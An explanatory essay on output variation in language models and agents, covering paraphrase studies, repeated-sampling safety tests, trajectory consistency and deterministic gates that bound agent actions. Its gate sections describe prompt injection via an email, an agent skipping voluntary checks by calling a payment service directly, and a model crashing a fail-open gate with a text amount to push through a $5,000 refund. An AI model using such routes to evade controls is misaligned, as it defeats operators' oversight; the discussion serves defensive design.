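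In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect with deterministic decoding. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased each question, and automated checks discarded paraphrases that changed the question's meaning or stayed too close to its wording. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the checks in 92% to 98% of cases.

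A model's average accuracy across the wordings was usually within 5 points of its accuracy on the original wording. Individual answers changed much more, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out in the average. If rewording turns 10 of 100 answers from right to wrong and another 10 from wrong to right, the score stays the same although 20 answers have changed. On SimpleQA, one of the factual sets, GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% with the original wording and 38.4% when the researchers took its most frequent grade for each question across all the wordings, but the two grades differed for 13.9% of the questions.

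The paper's headline figure is that up to 23% of questions change grade. The factual sets, however, use three grades: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Answers from Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, changed grade on 21.8% of SimpleQA questions, but the model was right on only about 1% of them with either method. Nearly all of the changes were therefore between incorrect and not attempted.

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) examines the best and worst results across rewordings of a problem instead of the average. The study ran eight open models at temperature zero on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Some rewordings only added spaces or polite phrases. Others retold the problem for a farmer or a detective, or split it into smaller questions. One model, Phi-4, solved 93.4% of the school mathematics problems with the original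 wording. It solved 99.2% with at least one wording and 38.2% with every wording.

A user who picks one wording should not expect a score of 38.2%. If each of 20 rewordings had an independent 5% chance of making a right answer wrong, only 36% of right answers would stay right under all 20. Across all the models and benchmarks, splitting a problem into smaller questions made 48.9% of correct answers wrong, while adding whitespace made 11.7% wrong.

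The exact figures depend on the language models that wrote the rewordings, checked their meaning and graded the answers. Thakur and colleagues did not compare these models' judgments with human ones. When they gave all three jobs to a different model, the average share of problems that a rewording broke fell from 45.9% to 34.0%, although the ranking of the tested models barely changed. In the paper's opening example, about the total thickness of four books, Phi-4 answered the split-up version by saying it had too little information. The paper prints only an abridged form of that version, without any of the thicknesses, so a reader can't tell whether Phi-4 made a mistake or the rewording left out information it needed.

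On the school mathematics problems, the gap between best and worst case was 61 points for Phi-4 and 88 points for Mistral-7B, a much weaker model. By that measure, the stronger model depended less on wording, which agrees with Faghih and colleagues' finding that larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent. Thakur and colleagues conclude instead that the best models' scores depend most on wording, because these models lose more correct answers than they gain. But a model that is already right 93% of the time has few wrong answers left to correct.

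Studies of prompt format have also reported large differences in scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier finding of a gap of up to 76 points between formats with the same meaning. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models scored 6 to 10 points lower when the researchers paraphrased multiple-choice questions.

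Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from the grading method. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template when it was graded by the probabilities it gave to the answer options, a common automatic method. When another language model judged Gemma-2's written answers instead, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates fell from 28 percentage points to half a point.

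Hua and colleagues therefore call prompt sensitivity largely an artifact of evaluation. Their human grading supports this for average scores, but less so for individual answers. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those from GPQA Diamond, one of the six question sets, the model answered correctly with some templates and incorrectly with others. They tested only 50 questions per set, with one model on each.

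None of these experiments used the leading models of 2026, but Rabanser and colleagues tested recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and gave each agent five paraphrases of every task. The newest models handled paraphrases modestly better than older ones. Paraphrasing still separated the models more clearly than simulated tool failures, which most models handled well. The paraphrase score divides accuracy on the paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals, so it misses changes when gains on some tasks offset losses on others.

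### What one greedy output hides

Rewording a prompt shows how a model responds to different inputs. Even for a single input, a greedy output shows only one of the answers to which the model assigns some probability.

Suppose that 2% of a model's sampled answers to a prompt are harmful, and that these all begin with "Sure" while the rest begin with "Sorry". Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token, so it starts with "Sorry", which has a probability of 98%. It never produces a harmful answer that contains a less probable token at any step. On a fully deterministic server, a tester who sends the prompt a thousand times with greedy decoding gets the same refusal every time and learns nothing after the first.

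If the tester samples instead, each answer has a 0.98 chance of being harmless. The chance that 100 independent answers are all harmless is 0.98 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.13. The tester therefore sees at least one harmful answer with probability

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Raising this to 95% takes 149 samples. The samples must be independent, since 100 requests with the same seed could return the same answer 100 times.

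Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic testing systematically underestimates rare dangerous outputs. This is true of the example above, but greedy decoding can also exaggerate a risk. Suppose an answer begins with "Sure" 40% of the time, "Sorry" 30% and "Unfortunately" 30%, and only the "Sure" answers are harmful. Greedy decoding then gives the harmful answer every time, although the model refuses in 60% of samples. A greedy test suits a product that uses greedy decoding, provided the testers try many prompt wordings, but it is a poor guide to a product that samples.

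Some safety researchers now send each prompt many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports an average failure rate of about 5.5% at temperature zero in its first phase, which tested a single model. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 responses for each combination of model, prompt and temperature and also found failures at temperature zero. The two papers share passages, so they are not independent confirmation. According to the second paper, testing with one or very few samples underestimates the risk of failure.

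The warning about single samples applies better to individual prompts than to averages. If a prompt has a 2% failure rate, one sample will show no failure 98% of the time. But a tester who draws one sample from each of 1,000 such prompts should expect about 20 failures, which correctly puts the average failure rate at about 2%.

One sample per prompt can't show how the failures are distributed. An average failure rate of 5.5% could mean that every prompt fails about one time in 18, or that 5.5% of the prompts fail every time. A fully deterministic model can only fail in the second way, so a failure at temperature zero is not necessarily a sign of randomness. An operator could block a few prompts that always fail, but would need some other safeguard if any prompt might fail occasionally.

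### The dispute over whether determinism matters

Some engineers hold that regulated or critical systems need repeatable outputs. Rabanser and colleagues give the best argument for this, which is that repeatability makes faults easier to find. Two agents might each succeed on 60% of attempts, but one always succeeds on the same 60 tasks in 100 and fails on the other 40, while the other has a 60% chance on every task. The first agent's owner can identify the 40 tasks, send them to staff and investigate the cause. The second agent could fail on any task, and a failure may disappear when an engineer tries to reproduce it.

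Repeatability also makes it easier to compare versions of a model. If the old version always gave one answer to a prompt and the new one always gives another, the update caused the change. If both versions vary, engineers need many runs to separate the effect of the update from chance. *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models* calls non-determinism a significant threat to the validity of experimental results. Repeatability also matters for fairness. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that approves the same refund request on three attempts and denies it on two, which could expose the airline to legal claims.

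These benefits are smaller when people write their own prompts. A deterministic model is certain to repeat a known failure only when it receives exactly the same input. Two airline passengers in the same situation will describe it differently, and the experiments on wording suggest that they could still get different decisions.

Constant errors can also be harder to notice. *Deterministic, But Not Reliable*, an essay prompted by Thinking Machines' post, points out that users are more likely to suspect a mistake if the answer changes between runs. A mistake that appears every time can look like normal behaviour. Repeatability can also help attackers, because a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once will do so every time. The essay still supports deterministic serving for diagnosis and audits, but not as evidence that a model is dependable.

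Other engineers hold that measured error rates matter and repeatability does not. *"Determinism" is the Biggest Cope in AI Adoption* (2026) argues that people who reject language models for being non-deterministic confuse repeatability with correctness. It compares AI to manufacturing, where companies using the Six Sigma quality method set an acceptable defect rate and keep measuring against it. Engineers have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, such as storage that keeps working when a disk fails.

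Theorems by Alan Turing and Henry Gordon Rice rule out a single procedure that checks every possible program, but engineers can still prove that a particular program is correct. The essay therefore goes too far when it cites these theorems to claim that nobody could ever guarantee software free of mistakes.

sklar.rocks' *Non-Determinism Doesn't Matter* (2026) describes a change of mind. Its author, a software engineer, used to consider varying output a severe limitation of AI programming tools. He now thinks that the result must be exact but the route to it need not be, since programmers have always reached the same result with different code. Where a step must come out the same every time, he has the AI write a tool for it, and agents then call the tested tool. This works well if someone can test the result, as with code. It is harder to apply to a judgment such as whether a customer deserves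 a refund, where there may be no test to run.

An error rate measured on one set of wordings may not hold for another. It also treats all errors alike unless someone weights them by severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

Joshi and colleagues make the broadest case against determinism as a default. They argue that forcing a language model to give one answer hides its uncertainty and prevents useful techniques such as self-consistency, in which the model solves a problem several times by different routes and the most common answer is chosen. If each attempt is right 70% of the time and errors are independent, the majority of five attempts is right 84% of the time. They would rather keep the distribution of answers and their meaning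 stable than reproduce outputs bit for bit, though they accept that exact repetition is extremely valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits.

Some applications need variety. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be of little use if it produced the same ideas every time.

However, much of Joshi and colleagues' argument is about greedy decoding, and a deterministic system doesn't have to decode greedily. Their definition of bitwise determinism excludes sampling, but a deterministic server can sample using recorded seeds and repeat every answer exactly. A tester could send the prompt from the earlier example with 100 different seeds and estimate how often the model gives a harmful answer. If two of the 100 answers were harmful, an engineer could regenerate those two from their seeds and look for the cause.

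## How often does an agent repeat its decisions and its steps?

An agent calls its model again after every tool result, so a single run gives the output many chances to change. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps, and two runs that have matched so far have a 98% chance of matching at the next step too. The chance that they match from beginning to end is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

About one rerun in three therefore departs from the original somewhere, although each step looks almost perfectly repeatable.

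The calculation simplifies by assuming that every step has the same independent chance of repeating. Some tasks are easier to repeat than others. If half of an agent's tasks always repeat and the other half have a 96% chance of repeating at each step, the average chance per step is still 98%, but 72% of runs match throughout instead of 67%. Earlier steps also affect later ones. *GraphACM* (2026), which proposes a way to compare an agent's runs, points out that once two runs diverge, the agent no longer chooses its actions under the same conditions. If it reads a different document at step 3, it has different text to work from at step 4, and its chance of matching the earlier run may fall far below 98%.

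### Where runs diverge

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) looked for the point at which coding agents diverge. They combined three open models with two scaffolds (the software that runs the agent's loop). Each of the six agents attempted 500 real programming issues ten times at temperature zero and ten times at a higher temperature, for a total of 60,000 runs.

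Runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their text. For one agent, temperature zero delayed the divergence but did not prevent it, moving the median position of the first differing token from 5 at the higher temperature to 56. The standard deviation of the success rate did not fall at temperature zero for any of the six agents, and it rose for some. One agent also solved only 20% of issues at temperature zero, compared with 31% at the higher temperature.

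In two runs at temperature zero, the model Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were identical in both runs. Then it wrote "Let me search for the Paginator class" in the first run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the second. In the first run, it searched a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory and solved the issue. The change of wording may not have caused the failure, since many later choices differed too.

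Retrieval, live data and tool failures add variation that no model setting controls. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a system for agents that work with images, lists changes in live search results among its sources of variation. If a tool fails on 1% of calls, an agent that makes 20 calls has an 18% chance of at least one failure. The agent may recover by trying again, as most recent models did in Rabanser and colleagues' tests with simulated failures, but the extra call still makes the run different.

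*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, found that scores varied most on tasks involving several applications. It suggests that these tasks have more points where an early choice, such as which application to open first, can change everything that follows. Scores can also be consistent but low, as when one model scored 0.10 in all three runs of a task.

### What can be compared between two runs

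Whether two runs count as the same depends on what one compares. Khatchadourian distinguishes five levels. For an agent that reviews refund requests and ends by writing "approve" or "refer to staff", they could reveal these differences:

| What one compares | A difference it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Final decision | The agent writes "approve" in one run and "refer to staff" in the other |
| Set of tools | Only one run includes a check of the customer's past refunds |
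| Order of tools, with repetitions | The agent looks up the order twice in one run |
| Tool names and arguments | Both runs include an order lookup, but for different order numbers |
| Names, arguments and results | The same lookup returns "delivered" in one run and "in transit" in the other |

If two runs match on a more detailed record, they also match on a less detailed one. For example, two runs with the same sequence of tool names, arguments and results also have the same tool order and the same set of tools. But an agent can use the same set of tools in a different order, or call them in the same order with different arguments.

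Two runs of an agent can reach the same decision, such as "approve", through different lookups. They can also make identical lookups, receive identical results and still end in different decisions, because the model generates the decision after the last call. The exception is when the decision is itself a tool call, such as a refund of a given amount, because two runs whose tool names and arguments all match have then made the same decision.

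Exact comparison counts two runs as different whether one includes a single extra lookup or takes a completely different approach. Many researchers therefore use similarity scores between 0 and 1, and *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) defines several of them. Different scores can give different values for the same two runs, so a reported similarity of 0.9 means little unless the report names the score. Suppose an agent calls tools A, B, C and D in one run and A, C, B and D in another. A score based on which tools the agent uses, or on how often it uses each one, is 1. A score based on edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into the other, is 0.5 because two of the four positions have to change.

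Researchers also need to combine several runs of each case into one figure. Khatchadourian's *Replayable Financial Agents* uses case unanimity, the share of cases on which every run agrees. This depends heavily on the number of runs. If an agent gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that k independent runs all agree is

0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ

This is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight, although the agent is the same.

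The later *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) instead uses the share of runs that give the most common result. For the agent in the example, this averages 91% with three runs and 90% with eight. The two measures can give very different figures for the same data. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4's agreement on decisions is 84% in the earlier paper and 94.7% in the later one, apparently for the same runs.

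### The same decision by different steps

The October 2026 version of *Replayable Financial Agents* analyses 2,957 recorded runs on two synthetic tasks with 50 cases each. In the compliance task, the agent investigates an alert about a transaction and decides whether to dismiss it, investigate further or escalate it. In the data task, it handles a faulty record, which it can repair automatically, quarantine or escalate. Models on a local machine ran each case eight times, and models on a provider's servers ran each case three times. These are some of the results, as percentages of cases on which all runs agreed:

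| Model | Task | Cases | Runs per case | Decision | Set of tools | Order of tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Data | 50 | 3 | 84 | 56 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Data | 25 | 3 | 64 | 36 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Compliance | 50 | 3 | 82 | 100 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Compliance | 44 | 3 | 68 | 59 | 41 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Compliance | 50 | 8 | 86 | 100 | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Compliance | 50 | 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

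On the data task, Claude Sonnet 4 repeated its decision on 84% of the cases but called its tools in the same order on only 26%, or 13 cases. Together, the two papers' figures imply that two of the three runs used the same order on another 25 cases, and that all three runs used different orders on the remaining 12.

GPT-OSS, by contrast, repeated its order of tools more often (on 92% of compliance cases) than its decision (on 86%). On three cases, it called the same tools in the same order every time but still reached different decisions.

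The table can't be used to rank the models because GPT-OSS and Qwen ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, while the Claude models ran at their provider's default temperature. Eight runs also give more opportunities for disagreement than three. Another model, Granite 3.3, scored 100% on every measure in the compliance task, but it never called a tool, so its path was empty each time.

In case DQ-001, the record with a negative trade price, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 ended in "quarantine" all three times but took different steps. In the first run, it consulted earlier fixes twice and then queried the reference data. It also made an escalation call, which it did not do in the other two runs. In those, it queried the reference data first and consulted earlier fixes three times.

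The "quarantine" label may have been the test software's default rather than the model's answer. The software stopped each agent after five turns, and all three runs of DQ-001 contain five tool calls. If the agent made one call per turn, it may have run out of turns before answering. The logs don't show whether this happened. But according to *DFAH-Bench*, "quarantine" was Claude Sonnet 4's most common decision on 49 of the 50 data cases, so defaults could account for some of the 84% agreement.

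Khatchadourian reports another serious flaw in the logs. When decisions changed between runs, the software rewrote the logs and left the tools' results empty, so the logs don't show what the tools returned in the cases where a reader would most want to know. The study also does not establish which decisions were correct or whether any change of path did harm.

Its models date from 2025 or earlier. For *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 in July 2026, three times per case, on the same number of cases. The new software recorded arguments and results, and marked unreadable decisions as invalid instead of entering a default. Ten of the 600 runs lacked a valid record, and Khatchadourian excluded all the runs in their groups, leaving 570. One combination of model and task fell one case short of the planned minimum.

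| Average share of runs that gave the most common result | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Order of tools | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Order of tools, arguments and results | 51.5% | 45.0% |

With three runs, the lowest possible score is 33.3%, which occurs when every run is different. The figures in the last row are therefore closer to the bottom of the scale than they look. By the same measure, the older Claude Sonnet 4 scored 94.3% for decisions and 73.3% for the order of tools. The test conditions changed between the two experiments, so these results don't prove that newer models vary more, but they don't suggest that the gap is closing either.

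Agreement can also be high when the logs are incomplete. In a separate test, Khatchadourian deleted the first recorded tool call from each of 48 runs, and agreement remained perfect because every run had lost the same call. Checking agreement therefore doesn't show whether the log contains every call.

### When different steps matter

Some changes of path are harmless. An agent that checks a customer's profile before a sanctions list usually learns the same things as one that checks them in the reverse order. The older records in *DFAH-Bench* include 627 groups of runs in which the decision always matched. The path varied in 122 of these groups. In 17 of them only the order changed, in 58 the agent called the same tools a different number of times, and in the other 47 it used different tools. In 36 of those 47, the changes involved a tool for control or action and not just a source of evidence.

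*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examined whether variation in steps is associated with failure. Six models each made ten attempts at each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up its sender and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result to the same request, so the variation came from the models, which ran at temperature 1. The average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments passed to them. On deliberately vague requests, such as one for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the argument score fell to 0.52.

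Agents completed 90% of runs correctly where the order of their tool calls was most consistent, compared with 61% elsewhere. The consistency of the arguments they passed to tools had no significant relationship with success. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign, and that an operator can use consistent tool order as a sign of reliability without knowing the right answers.

The evidence doesn't fully support either conclusion. The correlation between consistent order and success was 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in success. Part of that correlation comes from the grading, because a run counted as correct only if the agent had called all the required tools. The grading also accepted any argument that fitted a pattern, and many of the differences in arguments were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. But a changed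 argument can also be a serious error, such as refunding $600 instead of $60.

Case DQ-003 in *DFAH-Bench* contains both kinds of variation. Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and escalated the case each time. It worded its reason for escalating differently in each run, which alone makes the paths differ under exact comparison. It also changed the phrase it used to search for earlier fixes. In two runs, the search found a record of 50 earlier cases, all resolved by escalation. In the other run, it found nothing, and the agent still escalated.

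Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps, and recommends that operators monitor those steps. But the agents made only about two tool calls on easy tasks and three on hard ones, so they had few later steps in which to diverge. An agent that makes 50 calls might not follow this pattern.

### Whether the agent succeeds again

An agent that changes its steps may still complete the task every time. To measure how consistently an agent succeeds, researchers often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

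One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of issues in an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every issue had the same 34.4% chance of being solved, the last two figures would be 88% and 0.5%. The agent must therefore have solved some issues almost every time and others almost never, with a smaller group in between. The gap between its best case (solved at least once) and worst case (solved all five times) is 37.4 points. The paper's introduction gives this gap as at most 24.9 points, but that figure is the largest gain from allowing five attempts instead of one.

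Average scores are much steadier across runs than results on individual tasks. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran its whole test three times, and the standard deviation of the success rate was 1.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.7 for Kimi 2.6. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two runs of a coding agent at temperature zero and found that the result changed between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). With a second model, it changed on 12.7%. A developer choosing between two agents may need only the average, but someone who depends on one particular task needs to know whether the agent will complete it again.

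The most consistent recent result comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026), which ran GPT-6 Astra five times on each of 50 desktop computer tasks. Astra got the same score in all five runs on 48 of the tasks, and on 45 when it used a faster way of controlling the computer. Its average score was about 91%, which left little room for variation. The tasks were also short, with about six batches of actions each, and Astra may have taken different actions in runs that received the same score.

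Better models are not always more consistent. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, smaller models often repeated their results at least as well as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so their approach varies more. Agents were also more consistent in the types of action they took than in the order they took them. *Skill Roulette* (2026) reports that on the hardest tasks in another test, CAR-bench, leading agents succeeded in all three attempts less than half the time.

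Giving a model more time to reason may make its results more consistent. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) had Claude models build the same program repeatedly and found that the results varied less at higher effort settings. Each setting had only six or seven runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Fixing the steps in advance

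Developers can also reduce variation by giving the agent fewer choices. In one experiment in *DFAH-Bench*, two small local models had to use the same four tools on every case. Each model ran each of 50 cases eight times. Khatchadourian excluded one case for one model because of formatting errors. In every other case, the decision, arguments, results and even the final text were identical across all eight runs.

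*Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) found that a fixed workflow can appear to make an agent less reproducible. The study used two tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 clauses of a contract. Each task had four stages in a fixed order. In the fixed workflow, ordinary code moved the agent from one stage to the next, allowed one tool per stage, checked each result and retried a failed stage a limited number of times.

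Dhage ran each combination of task and model 100 times and measured the share of runs whose complete trace exactly matched the most common one:

| Task and model | Free agent | Fixed workflow | Fixed workflow with plan check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Contract, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Loans, Gemma-3-27B | 0.42 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Contract, Gemma-3-27B | 0.56 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

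The fixed workflow significantly improved reproducibility in one of the four combinations and reduced it in two. The small gain for Qwen on the loans was not significant.

The cause was the plan that the agent wrote before starting, which the trace included as free text. A run in which the agent wrote "load_document" did not match one in which it wrote "Load Document", even if everything else was the same. When Dhage compared the parts of the trace separately, only the plans varied much. The order of tools, the order of stages and the outputs matched perfectly or almost perfectly, with or without the fixed workflow.

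Dhage attributes the mixed results to chance in which wording dominated a batch of 100 runs. But the fall from 0.56 to 0.38 had a p-value below 0.001, so chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The fixed workflow may also have changed how the models worded their plans.

Dhage then added a check on the plan. The agent had to write its plan as a list of stages and tools in a set format, and ordinary code compared the list with the workflow before allowing any tool call. If the plan did not fit, the agent could try again, up to twice by default. Three of the four combinations then reached 1.00. The paper's table gives 0.980 for the fourth, Qwen on the loans, where the model failed to call a required tool in two runs, although the abstract reports 1.000 for all four.

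Much of this improvement comes from a change in what the software recorded. Once a plan passed the check, the software logged a standard version of it instead of the model's own text, which removed differences in wording from the measurement. Each stage had only one permitted tool, so probably only one plan could pass. The rise from 0.38 to 1.00 therefore doesn't mean that the agent's actions became almost three times as repeatable. Mandl and colleagues treat two plans as equivalent if they share the properties that later steps use, so plans that differed only in capitals and underscores would already have counted as equivalent.

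The check reduced token use by about 15% for both models compared with the free agent. Qwen also finished 14% to 25% sooner, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer. Dhage suggests that Gemma needed more attempts to write a valid plan, but did not count the retries.

Dhage chose two tasks that each have one correct order of steps, to separate variation from difficulty. An agent that investigates a suspicious payment has to choose each lookup based on the last result, so its developers can't list all the steps in advance.

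## How can a varying model be confined to permitted actions?

A developer who can't list an agent's steps in advance can still limit what the agent may do at each step. The refund agent described earlier may look up an order, refund up to $100 or escalate the case to staff. The model decides which of these to do and when, but the software gives it no way to do anything else. A system's bounded action set is the set of actions it can carry out in a given state, whatever its model outputs.

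Control engineers write this as a function. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, define a control policy as

σ : S → 2ᴬᶜᵗ

Here S is the set of possible states, Act is the set of all actions, and 2ᴬᶜᵗ is the set of all subsets of Act. For each state s, the policy gives a set of actions, σ(s). A heating controller could have σ(cold) = {on}, σ(mild) = {on, off} and σ(hot) = {off}. By this definition, a policy is deterministic only if it gives exactly one action for every state. The heating controller is not deterministic because σ(mild) contains two actions.

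Before the refund agent has found the order, its set of permitted actions might contain only lookups and escalation. Once it has found a $60 order, the set might also include all 6,000 possible refunds from one cent to $60. The agent is bounded but far from deterministic. If its developer permitted only one action in each state, the model would have nothing to choose.

*Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a similar definition for networks of cooperating programs, and treats a classical deterministic program as the special case in which the set has one member. However, its set contains only actions that are correct and safe in the circumstances, while a bounded action set contains every action the software permits, including those that turn out to be mistakes. A bounded action set therefore guarantees less, but ordinary code can enforce it.

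### Why the guarantee needs no assumption about the model

A gate is ordinary code that permits or refuses a proposed action by fixed rules before the system carries it out. Suppose that two things hold:

1. The system carries out an action a in state s only if the gate has permitted a in s.
2. The gate permits a in s only if a belongs to σ(s).

Every action the system carries out then belongs to σ(s). Neither condition refers to the model, so the conclusion holds at any temperature, for any prompt and after any change of model, even if an attacker has hidden instructions in an email the agent reads.

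*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states this result for gates that are correct, deterministic and consulted on every action. Strictly, the result doesn't need determinism. A gate that randomly rejected some permitted refunds would still block every forbidden one. The reasons for making gates deterministic have more to do with audits.

Testing the agent gives a much weaker result. If 1,000 test runs produce no forbidden refund, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, and only for prompts like the ones in the test. An instruction in the prompt, such as "never refund more than $100", is weaker still. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) notes that such instructions make a forbidden action less likely but contain no mechanism to stop it.

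The guarantee now depends on assumptions about the surrounding software instead of the model. Someone has to establish that every route to the payment service passes through the gate, that the service pays the amount the gate checked, and that the agent can't edit the gate's code. An agent that can write and run its own programs might call the payment service directly. Kaptein and colleagues therefore distinguish enforced checks, which no action can avoid, from voluntary ones, where the agent calls the gate and could skip the call. They describe their own company's product as something agents call before each step, so its guarantee holds only if nothing in the agent's software can skip the call.

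The guarantee also says nothing about whether the agent is useful, since a gate that refuses everything satisfies it perfectly.

### From a fixed list to a gate

The simplest way to bound an agent is to make it choose from a list of permitted actions. The software can compare the model's answer with the list and use a default, such as escalation, if nothing matches. Alternatively, the decoder can rule out unwanted tokens before it picks one. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, denying the request had a probability of 0.019. If the operator removes that option, the decoder divides the other three probabilities by their sum, 0.981, so the chance of looking up the order rises from 0.637 to 0.649. The agent's choice still varies among the three remaining actions, but it can never deny the request.

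A model limited to a short list of actions can still often choose the wrong one. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) had GPT-4o, an older model, choose one of five actions for each of 800 university students, such as sending a reminder, arranging a call from a tutor or doing nothing. At day 56 of the course, a reference rule that used the students' final results called for no action in 70.1% of cases. GPT-4o recommended action for 73% of the students, always from the list. Even if it found every student who needed help by that rule, it recommended unnecessary action for at least 43% of all the students. The reference rule was Atkinson's own, and a different one would give a different figure.

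Most tool calls also have arguments, which a schema can restrict. A schema is a machine-readable description of a permitted format. The refund agent's schema might require one of three tool names, an eight-digit order number and an amount between 0.01 and 100. Some servers apply the schema during decoding by ruling out any token that would break the format. Otherwise, the software checks the finished output and prompts the model again if the output doesn't fit the schema.

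A schema can't tell whether the eight-digit number belongs to this customer's order or someone else's. As Mandl and colleagues note, it can validate the structure of an output without ensuring that the meaning is correct. To check ownership, the software has to compare the proposed call with facts from outside the model's output, and this is the job of a gate. The sequence in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* is typical:

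1. The model proposes an action in a structured format.
2. The gate decides whether to permit it, using facts such as the user's identity.
3. If the gate permits it, trusted software converts the action into a real tool call.

A gate for the refund agent could look like this:

```
gate(action, state):
    if action.tool == "escalate":
        return ALLOW
    order = state.orders.find(action.order_id)
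    if order is missing or order.customer != state.customer:
        return DENY
    if action.tool == "look_up_order":
        return ALLOW
    if action.tool == "refund":
        if 0 < action.amount <= 100
           and order.refunded + action.amount <= order.price:
            return ALLOW
    return DENY
```

The value of `state.customer` must come from the login system, because a customer could persuade the model that he is someone else. The gate allows a $60 refund for the cracked kettle and blocks one of $5,000. It also blocks a refund of −$60, which is below the $100 limit but might charge the customer. The last line blocks every tool the developer did not list.

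What happens after a refusal varies between designs. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a gate is a function of the tool's name, its arguments and the state of the database. If it refuses a call, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result and can try something else. In *Agentao* (2026), the software can also ask a person to confirm an action, instead of allowing or refusing it outright. It applies some safety checks before the ordinary rules, so that a broad permission can't override those checks.

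The designs also differ in what happens if the gate crashes. The software in *Reason Less, Verify More* records the error and lets the call through, so that a bug in a gate doesn't block legitimate work. This undermines the guarantee, because the model's output can crash the gate and so bypass it. For example, the model might write the amount as the text "5000" instead of the number 5000. Python raises an error when it compares text with a number, so the refund gate would crash and the $5,000 refund would go ahead. Kaptein and colleagues argue that where regulation demands a guarantee, a gate that fails must block the action.

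*NOMOS* (2026) tests a gate that checks an agent's calls against a company's written policy. Software translates the policy into rules once, and ordinary code then applies the rules to every call that changes something. In one set of 288 attack tests, the agent issued the call the attacker wanted 122 times, and the gate blocked all 122 calls.

### When refusing an action is not enough

Refusal works for the refund agent because a short delay in paying does little harm, but an aircraft in a dive needs a command that pulls it up. Engineers have long handled such cases with a design called Simplex, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. Simplex pairs a simple baseline controller with an advanced one that performs better but may be too complex to verify. A decision module monitors the system and switches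 control to the baseline when danger approaches. Engineers certify the decision module and the baseline in advance, but not the advanced controller, which could be a neural network.

The decision module has to switch early enough for the baseline controller to succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) defines a safe region, which contains the states that engineers accept, such as those in which a car has not hit anything. It also defines a smaller recovery region, which contains the states from which the baseline controller can always keep the car within the safe region.

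Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its baseline controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres

A car 30 metres from a wall is still in the safe region, but it has left the recovery region and will crash even if the baseline takes over at once. If the decision module checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the module must switch at about 42 metres. This calculation assumes a dry road. On ice, with braking at 1 metre per second squared, the car would need 200 metres to stop.

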